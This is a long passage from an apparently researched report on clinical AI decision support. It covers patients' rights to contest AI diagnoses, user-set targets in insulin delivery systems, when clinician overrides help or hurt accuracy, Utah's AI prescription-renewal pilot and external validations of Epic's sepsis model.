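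They list thirteen things a patient may need to know, including where her data came from, who labelled the training data, how developers tested the system, which inputs mattered most, what other diagnoses were possible and who is responsible for the decision. Suppose a model rates a woman's risk of a heart attack as high. She asks which inputs mattered and learns that her record lists her as a smoker, though she has never smoked. Staff can correct the record and run the model again. Without that answer, she could only have said that the score seemed wrong.

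Ploug and Holm would require physicians to tell every patient about any use of AI advice. The hospital would supply the rest of the thirteen facts only to patients who contested the advice. They argue that these requirements would not rule out the most accurate models, because nobody would have to retrace a model's whole calculation. The hospital would need only facts about the model's development and testing, and the main inputs behind the diagnosis.

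The last item may be hard to supply when the system is a language model, because the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced its output. In that case, the patient would do better to ask a physician to review her case from the beginning.

Ploug and Holm agree that patients should be able to contest diagnoses made by physicians as well as by software. Critics might otherwise call it unfair to single out software, since physicians can also be biased and cannot fully explain their own thinking. Patients would need to ask physicians different questions, because nobody can ask for a physician's training data. Ploug and Holm concede that hospitals would have to pay to collect the information and train staff to explain it.

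In their 2023 article, Ploug and Holm favour a right to a second opinion over a right to refuse. Refusal lets a patient avoid a faulty system but does not correct it. The patient also loses the system's benefits, and as systems improve, fewer patients will accept that loss. Ploug and Holm even argue that patients should have a right to a fully automated decision where it is likely to produce a better outcome, alongside the GDPR's right to avoid one.

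The second opinion could come from another AI system, provided it is independent. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about four of the same cancers, so the second will catch about 16 of the 20 that the first missed. If both models were trained on the same hospitals' records and miss 15 of the same cancers, the second will catch only five, and the patient might leave with more confidence than the second opinion justified. When the models disagree, a physician still has to decide which result to accept or order another test.

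Where Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or the patient's consent, the patient can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the result. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* points out that nobody has to act on her view. A physician must be available to reconsider the decision, but may leave it unchanged after hearing her.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person the right to have the hospital explain what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a human made with the system's help.

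But Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's own list, such as those for emergency triage. It does not cover a cancer-treatment model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. But the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a hospital could argue that it need not explain anything until then.

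### Changing the settings: automated insulin delivery

None of these laws lets patients change a system's settings, but many people with type 1 diabetes do so routinely. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and too much can cause a seizure within hours. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump without anyone's approval, so it goes beyond decision support. Its users still control settings that hospital patients never see.

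The main setting is the target, the blood-sugar level the system aims for. Makers differ in how much choice they allow. These were the options when each product first went on sale in the United States.

| System | Target the user could set (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Medtronic MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120, with a temporary target of 150 |
| Insulet Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150 in steps of 10, different at different times of day |
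| Tandem Control-IQ | None; it aimed for 112.5 to 160, with preset ranges for sleep and exercise |

Choosing a blood sugar target is a value judgement of the kind McDougall described. A lower target may reduce long-term damage but leaves less margin before blood sugar falls too far. Someone who lives alone or drives for a living might sensibly aim higher than someone whose partner would notice a seizure.

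Open-source insulin delivery systems give users far more control. Volunteers, many of them with diabetes, publish the code, and each user builds from it an app that controls a compatible pump. Users can set their own targets, cap the insulin the app may deliver, decide whether it gives small extra doses automatically, and rewrite the program. One such app, AndroidAPS, requires new users to complete a series of tasks before it will adjust insulin automatically.

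*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports a 24-week trial that randomly assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. Time in the recommended glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the app and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or over three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, but 97 people are too few to rule out rare accidents.

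Control-IQ, which has fixed targets, also did well. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was 11 percentage points. The three-point gap between the trials can't be attributed to user control, because they enrolled different people. Both trials compared automation with no automation, and neither randomly assigned some users to choose their own targets and others to keep a default.

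Diabetes also suits patient control unusually well. Users see the effect of a change within hours, practise for years and take most of the risk themselves. A patient with sepsis has none of these advantages. Diabetes compares better with other long illnesses that people manage at home, such as heart failure, where patients might set the threshold at which a monitor alerts them.

If a commercial insulin pump delivers the wrong dose at a glucose target its maker allows, the maker may be liable for the design. A physician who recommends a low target to someone prone to severe low blood sugar may be liable for the advice. Someone who builds an open-source system has no manufacturer to claim against, and the volunteers who wrote the code disclaim any warranty, so in practice the builder bears most of the loss. In 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after one user received an insulin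 overdose.

Physicians are unsure whether to help patients who use open-source insulin delivery systems. The consensus statement *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune and colleagues, 2022) urged clinicians to support patients who choose them. Refusing to discuss the settings will not make a patient stop using the app, and may leave the patient to adjust it alone. In January 2023, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on one of the open-source programs. That version has a manufacturer with legal duties, but a user who rewrites its code is running software that nobody else has tested.

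## Whether overrides help patients, and the case for limiting them

A clinician who overrides a system may correct its mistake, but she may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When the system is seldom wrong, she has more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Some people therefore want hospitals to limit overrides wherever a system has a better record than the clinicians who override it. A few would let software make some decisions without a clinician.

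### The case for limiting overrides

TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that AI alone is likely to be better at the "cognitive" parts of medicine than physicians working alone or with AI. The viewpoint predicts that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills. Its writers include ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, as well as Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, who founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. The Khoslas could profit if hospitals relied more on AI, which is a good reason to examine the evidence closely but doesn't make the argument wrong.

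Medicine already limits some overrides. A nurse who doubts a laboratory's potassium result can order another test, but she can't replace the figure with her own estimate, because the laboratory can measure potassium more accurately than she can estimate it. Supporters of limits would treat a well-tested diagnostic model in much the same way, letting the clinician ask for more information or a second opinion but not substitute her own answer.

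The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, rejects this. The AMA announced that its delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), makes physicians responsible for balancing risks and for intervening when technology fails an individual patient.

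A clinician writing for the research firm Advisory Board (2026) defended the same position from experience, recalling times when following the data alone would have led to a different outcome. Such memories show that a clinician's instinct can matter, but they don't establish how often overrides help, because a physician usually notices when her override saves someone but may never learn that an alert she dismissed was correct.

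### When overrides improve accuracy

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. When the system is wrong, the clinician overrides it with probability *s*, and her own decision is then right with probability *c*. When the system is right, she overrides it with probability *f* and gets the answer wrong.

If she always follows the system, she is right in a share *a* of cases. If she is free to override it, she keeps *a*(1 − *f*) of those right answers and gains (1 − *a*)*sc* by correcting mistakes. Overrides therefore improve accuracy when

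(1 − *a*) · *s* · *c* > *a* · *f*

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she introduces one. The table assumes that she overrides half of the wrong outputs (*s* = 0.5) and then decides correctly 80% of the time (*c* = 0.8).

| System is right | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Largest share of right outputs she can override before accuracy falls |
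|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

A clinician who corrects 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right outputs would improve on a system that is 90% accurate, correcting 40 errors per 1,000 cases and introducing 18. With a 98% accurate system, she would correct 8 and introduce about 20. A hospital that upgrades its model may therefore turn useful overrides into harmful ones, even if clinicians do nothing differently.

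Telling staff to be more suspicious may not help, because suspicion tends to raise both *s* and *f*. With the 98% system, catching 70% of wrong outputs instead of 50% would correct about three more errors per 1,000 cases. But if the added suspicion also raised wrongful overrides from 0.5% to 1% of right outputs, it would introduce about five more errors. Training has to help clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones, for example by showing them which patients the model tends to misjudge.

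The value of *c* depends on the decision. If the only choice is whether to treat, a clinician who rejects a wrong answer automatically chooses the right one, so *c* is 1. If she must pick one of ten antibiotics, she can reject the software's wrong choice and still pick another wrong one.

The overall figure for *a* can also be misleading. At the invented hospital, 62 sepsis alerts a month came within half an hour after physiotherapy, and only two were correct. A nurse who dismisses such an alert is usually right, however accurate the model is for other patients. The case for limiting overrides is therefore strongest for types of output that have proved accurate when measured separately, and weakest when the clinician has relevant information that the model lacks.

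A hospital can find out whether its overrides improve accuracy by counting how many corrected an error and how many introduced one, without estimating all four probabilities. Overrides that replaced one wrong answer with another don't change accuracy. The hospital won't find the wrong outputs that clinicians accepted this way, so it also needs to check a sample of accepted outputs if it wants to know how much better its staff could do.

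### When some errors are worse than others

The condition treats every error as equally bad, which is often a serious mistake. The invented hospital has 70 sepsis cases per 1,000 admissions. Its model classifies 614 patients correctly at the low threshold and 865 at the high threshold. A model that never raised an alert would correctly classify the 930 patients who don't have sepsis. Nobody would choose that model, since a missed case can kill a patient and a false alarm usually takes some of a nurse's time.

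Suppose an uncorrected system error does *k* times as much harm as an error introduced by an override. Overrides then help when *k*(1 − *a*)*sc* is greater than *af*. For the clinician who corrects 8 of the 98% system's errors and introduces about 20, *k* must exceed about 2.5. That could easily be true if the system sometimes fails to warn of a dangerous drug interaction and her mistaken overrides only lead to extra blood tests.

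Even when nurses are usually right to dismiss alerts, following every alert may also be better if missed cases matter much more than false alarms. Suppose nurses correctly dismiss 186 of the low threshold's 372 false alarms but also dismiss 6 of its 56 correct alerts. They avoid 31 needless responses for each case they miss. That is worthwhile for a hospital that would accept at most ten false alarms to catch one more case, but not for one that would accept fifty.

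A hospital could therefore limit only the overrides that dismiss an alert. It might let any nurse call for help for a patient the model rates as low risk, but require nurses to examine a patient with a very high score before dismissing the alert. Nurses could still act on something the model missed, and it would be harder to wrongly dismiss an alert, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Drug alerts and the Kenyan clinics

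Drug alerts have the longest history of any decision support, but researchers have seldom tested them well. In *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005) noted that few studies had assessed whether alerts reduced errors involving drugs and laboratory results in outpatient primary care. There are many more studies now. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69, including 25 on drug-interaction alerts, but only 13 of the 69 are randomised trials.

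Only two of those 13 trials concealed the allocation, so that the people enrolling participants did not know which group came next. Without concealment, they may steer particular participants into one group. The other 56 studies compared results before and after a change, and only 12 of those accounted for seasonal influences. If a hospital switches on an antibiotic alert in October, winter infections will change its prescribing whether or not the alert works.

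Even a well-run trial of decision-support software may not settle whether clinicians should be free to override it. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* includes a trial from Atlanta that compared software for insulin infusions with a standard paper form. Such a trial can show whether the software is better than the form. To test the effect of overrides, researchers would have to let one group of clinicians reject the software's advice freely and restrict the other group.

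The Kenyan trial of AI Consult allows a rough test of the condition, because a panel of physicians rated both the advice and the clinical officers' responses. By the panel's ratings, at most 82 of the 1,000 red alerts gave bad advice. The officers ignored 232 of the alerts altogether, and even if these included all 82, at least 150 of them gave good advice. By the same ratings, the officers rejected good advice nearly twice as often as bad, and possibly much more often.

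The result is similar if partial compliance counts as an override, which brings the total to 805. The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified, so it can have accepted at most 284 of the 805 overrides, or about 35%.

These figures support limiting overrides, but they don't settle the question. The panel read records but did not meet the patients. An officer might have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it, or chosen another treatment that was just as good. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so the figures don't apply to the tool's routine advice.

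More importantly, the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure. Perhaps the officers ignored good advice, or perhaps most patients would have recovered whatever the officers did. The trial can't show which is true, because it randomly assigned only the tool, and every officer who had it could ignore it. Before anyone makes the advice compulsory, a new trial could compare officers who may ignore red alerts freely with officers who must call a colleague before ignoring one.

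Penda's history suggests that the override rate depends partly on the tool's design. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the company first put decision trees for common conditions into its record system, but fixed rules could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. An early language-model version brought some improvements in care. Penda then concluded that the tool had to interrupt at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, and that getting more clinicians to use it would require their help in improving it. Making advice timely and easy to act on may reduce wrongful overrides without restricting clinicians.

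### Clinicians, AI and both together

AI now often does better than physicians on written test cases. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Gupta, a physician in Gurgaon, describes a 2026 *Nature* study that used 311 cases with simulated medical records. An autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

Those two figures don't show what would happen if physicians could override MIRA. Suppose MIRA's mistakes and the physicians' are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, MIRA would be wrong in 122, and physicians would be right in about 95 of those. Physicians would also be wrong in about 192 of the 878 cases MIRA got right. A physician who imposed her own answer whenever she disagreed would therefore correct about 95 errors and introduce about 192, lowering accuracy to her own 78.1%.

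But if she overrode MIRA only when she had strong evidence, she might keep most of the 95 corrections and avoid most of the 192 errors. She could then do better than either MIRA or herself alone, even though she is less accurate than MIRA. The prediction in JAMA that AI alone will beat the combination therefore requires both that AI be more accurate than physicians and that physicians be bad at judging when to override it.

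Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who used AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Adding a clinician to AI therefore helped much less reliably than adding AI to a clinician. Gupta suspects that experienced clinicians may dismiss the software while younger ones accept it uncritically. The same team can therefore reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in another.

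Automation bias can make a clinician less accurate with a system than without it. Suppose she is right 75% of the time alone, and a hospital gives her a model that is right only 60% of the time for her patients. Because she trusts it, she overrides only 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When she overrides a wrong answer, she makes the right decision 80% of the time. She will be right in about 67% of cases, so her overrides help compared with following every output, but she would still do better without the model. A hospital should compare the results of the system alone, the clinician alone and the two together, because comparing only two of these could lead it to keep a model it should switch off.

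Test cases also differ from real care. The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the agency running Medicare has cited a study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO tool diagnosed 85.5% of test cases correctly and practising physicians about 20%. Those cases were deliberately hard, whereas a family physician mostly sees common illnesses and can refer a patient who puzzles her to a specialist.

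Test cases also come written down, whereas a real patient's record may lack a crucial fact. A good score on written cases is therefore a reason to test a system on a ward, but not to forbid overrides there.

The two Kenyan studies suggest that fewer diagnostic errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients either. If a hospital wants to restrict overrides for patients' benefit, it should ask for evidence about health outcomes, especially where the restriction could delay care.

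### Required reasons, second opinions and escalation

Hospitals can make overrides harder without forbidding them, by requiring the clinician to write a reason or get a colleague's agreement. The table uses invented numbers to compare these designs for a system that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. The numbers are based on the assumptions that clinicians who must write a reason drop some good overrides and more bad ones, and that a colleague is even better at recognising the bad ones.

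| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| Free override | 8 | 20 | 968 |
| Override with a written reason | 6 | 10 | 976 |
| Override if a colleague agrees | 6 | 5 | 981 |

Requiring a second opinion gives the best result here, but only one more correct decision than forbidding overrides. If each of the system's errors does five times as much harm as an error the clinician introduces, every kind of override is better than none. Free overrides then prevent harm equal to 40 of the clinician's errors and add harm equal to 20, for a net gain of 20. Requiring a written reason also gains 20, and requiring a second opinion gains 25. A hospital that ranked the four rules by accuracy alone would put free overrides last.

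Writing a reason for an override takes little time and helps whoever reviews the alerts later. If forty nurses write "just back from physiotherapy", reviewers can see what to fix. But requiring a reason works badly when the screen offers a menu and the first item is always acceptable. Staff will learn to click that item, and the hospital will get neither better decisions nor useful data. A short free-text box takes longer to analyse but is harder to fill in without thinking.

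Second opinions take more time, but few cases need one. In the example, the clinician proposes about 30 overrides per 1,000 cases (10 of wrong outputs and 20 of right ones), so a colleague reviews only those 30. The colleague should look at the patient or the record before seeing the software's answer. Otherwise she may simply side with the software, which would make overrides harder without improving them.

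Hard stops suit only a few decisions. Suppose that each year physicians try to give 100 patients on warfarin an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding more likely, and 90 of those patients could easily take a different one. A hard stop protects those 90 from that added risk. The other ten have infections that only this antibiotic will treat, and they must wait for a pharmacist to approve the order. The rule may be worthwhile if a pharmacist answers within minutes at any hour, but it could do serious harm if the request waits until morning. A hospital that installs a hard stop should therefore measure delays as well as prevented orders, and provide a way to bypass it in an emergency.

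A hospital can also let physicians ask for advice when they want it. A randomised trial in Quebec by Tamblyn and colleagues compared advice on demand with computer-triggered alerts that physicians could customise, according to *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*. Advice on demand should reduce needless interruptions, but a physician who has forgotten that her patient takes warfarin won't think to ask about it.

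With escalation, the software instead passes difficult cases to a clinician. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases: 784 of the 800 clear cases (98%), but only 116 of the other 200. If it passes those 200 to a clinician who gets 150 of them right, the total rises to 934. The unrestricted override in the earlier example, with 40 errors corrected and 18 introduced, would give 922.

Escalation can thus use a clinician's time better than having her check every output. However, it depends on the system flagging difficult cases, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The hospital should keep checking a random sample of the cases that the system did not escalate, because errors in those cases would otherwise go unnoticed.

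Physicians could also review the results of care that involved AI. The AMA's *Resolution 5 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the association in April, recommended that hospital medical staffs hold regular physician-led meetings about every patient whose care involved AI recommendations. The meetings would cover outcomes and any delayed consequences of earlier care. These reviews could reveal both bad advice and bad overrides, which no alert log shows by itself.

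Reviewing every patient would take too much time at most hospitals, though. At five minutes each, the 428 monthly alerts from the invented hospital's low threshold would take about 36 hours of meeting time a month for each physician involved. A hospital would learn nearly as much from reviewing all the overrides, all the serious harms and a random sample of the rest.

### Authority that depends on evidence

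In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI agents, meaning software that can carry out several steps of clinical work without a person directing each one. The right to override such software is of little use after it has acted, and *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the particular danger that a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene.

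The central principle of the AMA's nonbinding framework is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under the framework, those who introduce clinical AI software should ask four questions: what clinical function it performs, what shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome.

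This principle is hard to reconcile with the policy that the AMA's delegates had adopted four months earlier. If AI should never be an autonomous decision-maker, no amount of evidence could justify giving it that authority. The October framework is more reasonable because it lets a hospital give software more autonomy when the evidence justifies it, and withdraw that autonomy when performance falls or the technology changes. It also implies, though the AMA did not put it this way, that a physician's authority to override should depend partly on evidence about how well physicians use that authority.

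Physicians may resist that implication. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reported that the AMA's delegates voted in November to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline AI advice. Such a law need not stop a hospital from requiring a second opinion. An association that asks for evidence that software works should also accept some measurement of its own members' decisions.

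Kallur explains that the review should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are worse, which is sensible, but the framework also leaves hospitals to judge how much evidence is enough. A hospital could make the principle more precise by setting its standards before a trial begins. For a sepsis model, it might let clinicians override freely at first and review their overrides for six months. If overrides of very high scores caused more harm than they prevented, it could then require a second opinion for those scores alone. Whenever the maker changed the model, the hospital would allow free overrides again until it had reviewed the new version.

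### Utah's prescription renewals and other autonomous uses

Some systems already act within limits that a clinician or regulator has set in advance. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. As Gupta explains in Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software may withhold its advice or direct the patient to seek help. The clinician doesn't approve each dose, but she can change the limits if they turn out to be wrong for the patient.

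Utah's pilot was designed to go further by having software renew prescriptions without a physician. The health technology company Doctronic runs the pilot under an agreement with the state. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the software checks their prescription history and asks them clinical questions. It sends suitable renewals to a pharmacy and refers uncertain cases to a physician. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections.

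The software cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A physician has already decided that the patient needs the medicine, so the software only has to check whether anything has changed. Utah officials hoped that quicker renewals would lower costs and reduce the number of patients who miss their medicines. A safe automatic renewal would benefit someone whose blood-pressure tablets run out on Friday and whose physician can't see him for a month.

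But renewals are not always routine. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires rechecking doses, side effects and new drug interactions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. The state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every recommendation. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board still wanted the pilot halted in July.

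The state's results for the first five months come from that supervised phase. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

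Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would have wanted more information for about 65 of them. Without physician review, those 65 patients would have received their drugs anyway. Most of them might have been fine, since a physician who asks for a blood test often gets a normal result. The state could find out by recording how often the extra information changed the physician's decision. If it changed two decisions in 65, review would look like a poor use of physicians' time, but if it changed thirty, the software would not be ready to work alone.

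The agreement rate may also overstate how well the software performs, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, a physician could renew a blood-pressure drug without knowing that the patient had fallen twice that week. A fairer test would compare the software's recommendations for some of the patients with the decisions of physicians who questioned those patients themselves and had not seen the recommendations.

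Doctronic's own evidence is an even weaker guide to renewals. The company told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care is a different task, and the AI could match a physician's plan that was itself wrong. These figures don't support a co-founder's claim that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

Under the original plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the software would then handle that class alone. Even if they found no dangerous errors in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 120 dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals. A larger review would narrow the uncertainty, and continued checks of a random sample would catch problems that appeared later. The number of cases reviewed should also depend on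 the drug, because a mistaken renewal is usually less serious for a skin cream than for a blood thinner.

Utah could run the pilot only because its officials waived legal requirements that would have prevented it. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot was still under way in October 2026, when the physician and blogger Yesil described algorithms as handling routine renewals to ease a shortage of clinicians (*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, 2026). California's AB 1979, by contrast, forbids health facilities to let AI perform reserved clinical functions independently.

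When software works without case-by-case review, the important override is the power to stop it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar, warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. For example, an AI that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets might later begin adjusting the dose. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI. A licence could list the tasks a system may perform, require a new examination before the company added another, and give a named regulator the power to suspend the system.

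Federal officials may want less caution. In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published a roadmap that proposes judging clinical AI by whether it is "better than today". According to the National Law Review, the roadmap is not binding, puts low-risk uses first, and envisions a national standard in place of separate state rules. The agency is right that nobody should compare software with a perfect physician, but the care patients get today varies a great deal. Software that makes a few more mistakes than an attentive family doctor could help someone who would otherwise go without his medicine, but it could harm the doctor's patients if their clinic used it to replace her.

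## Whether changing settings locally helps patients

An override affects one patient, while a new threshold or a retrained model affects everyone the hospital treats afterwards. The best evidence on such changes comes from studies of Epic's sepsis model, which cover many hospitals, two versions of the model and different settings. These studies give good support for choosing the threshold locally. Retraining may also help, but its effect is hard to isolate. Most studies measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether patients recover.

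### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model with little independent evidence that it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. It left out stays in the few units where staff could already see the alerts, because the alerts might have changed treatment. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays examined.

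Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* wrongly took this to mean that the model identified patients at risk 63% of the time. The AUC compares pairs of patients and doesn't depend on any threshold, so it doesn't measure how often the model identifies patients at risk.

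The researchers also found that, at a threshold of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, so about one alert in eight was correct, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). Staff had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases, so they would have had to check about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

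### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said physicians and nurses on the wards would need a higher one (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic added that the model was meant to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found 183 of them.

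Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who responds to the alerts. But Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Michigan had adopted a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases and could not have improved the AUC.

A later study of five hospitals evaluated the model at a higher threshold. TechTarget reported that the model was more accurate than three older scoring methods, but its alerts came too late to be of much use. According to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded this time that the threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used. Both of Epic's replies are reasonable, since a low threshold produces too many alerts and a high one produces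 them late. Moving the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other, so a hospital needs a better model to reduce both.

Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told TechTarget that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a physician intervened. His team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. Hospitals bill differently, so billing codes only roughly indicate who had sepsis.

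How the onset of sepsis is defined matters more. If onset is defined as the time a physician starts treatment, a model can score well by predicting what physicians already believe. The first version even used antibiotic orders as an input, so an alert could go off because a physician had ordered antibiotics, which gives her no new information.

A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, supported this suspicion. The model seemed accurate when the researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). By then, clinicians already suspected the disease. A hospital that includes those late scores when it picks a threshold will overestimate how much the alerts can help.

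### Why results varied between hospitals

Researchers next compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

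Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the AUC for each hospital. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where the rate was below 5%. A hospital with an AUC of 0.54 can't fix the model by moving the threshold, and should retrain it, replace it or switch it off.

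Local habits can also affect a model's accuracy. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, separate problems that a model's builders can control from those inherent in clinical data, including each site's practices. For example, one hospital may measure lactate, which rises in severe sepsis, only when a physician is worried, while another measures it in everyone. A model trained at the first hospital may learn to treat the test itself as a warning sign, and it will then raise false alarms at the second.

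### Michigan's suspension of the alerts

Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) says the alerts stopped after nurses reported that there were too many.

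Those researchers later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

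The counts confirmed what the nurses had said about their workload, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Digital Health Insights calls the alerts false, but some may have correctly identified patients who were getting worse, while directing staff to a protocol for bacterial sepsis that did not suit COVID-19.

The committee was still right to act without waiting for a study. Nurses were short of time, and the hospital could turn the alerts back on, as it later did. But the counts can't show whether any patients with bacterial sepsis received antibiotics later because the alerts were off.

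### Epic's second version

Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's own results with the average from independent tests.

| What the Epic tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
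| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Only the deterioration tool performed about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. Every tool's results varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to how it will perform at any one hospital.

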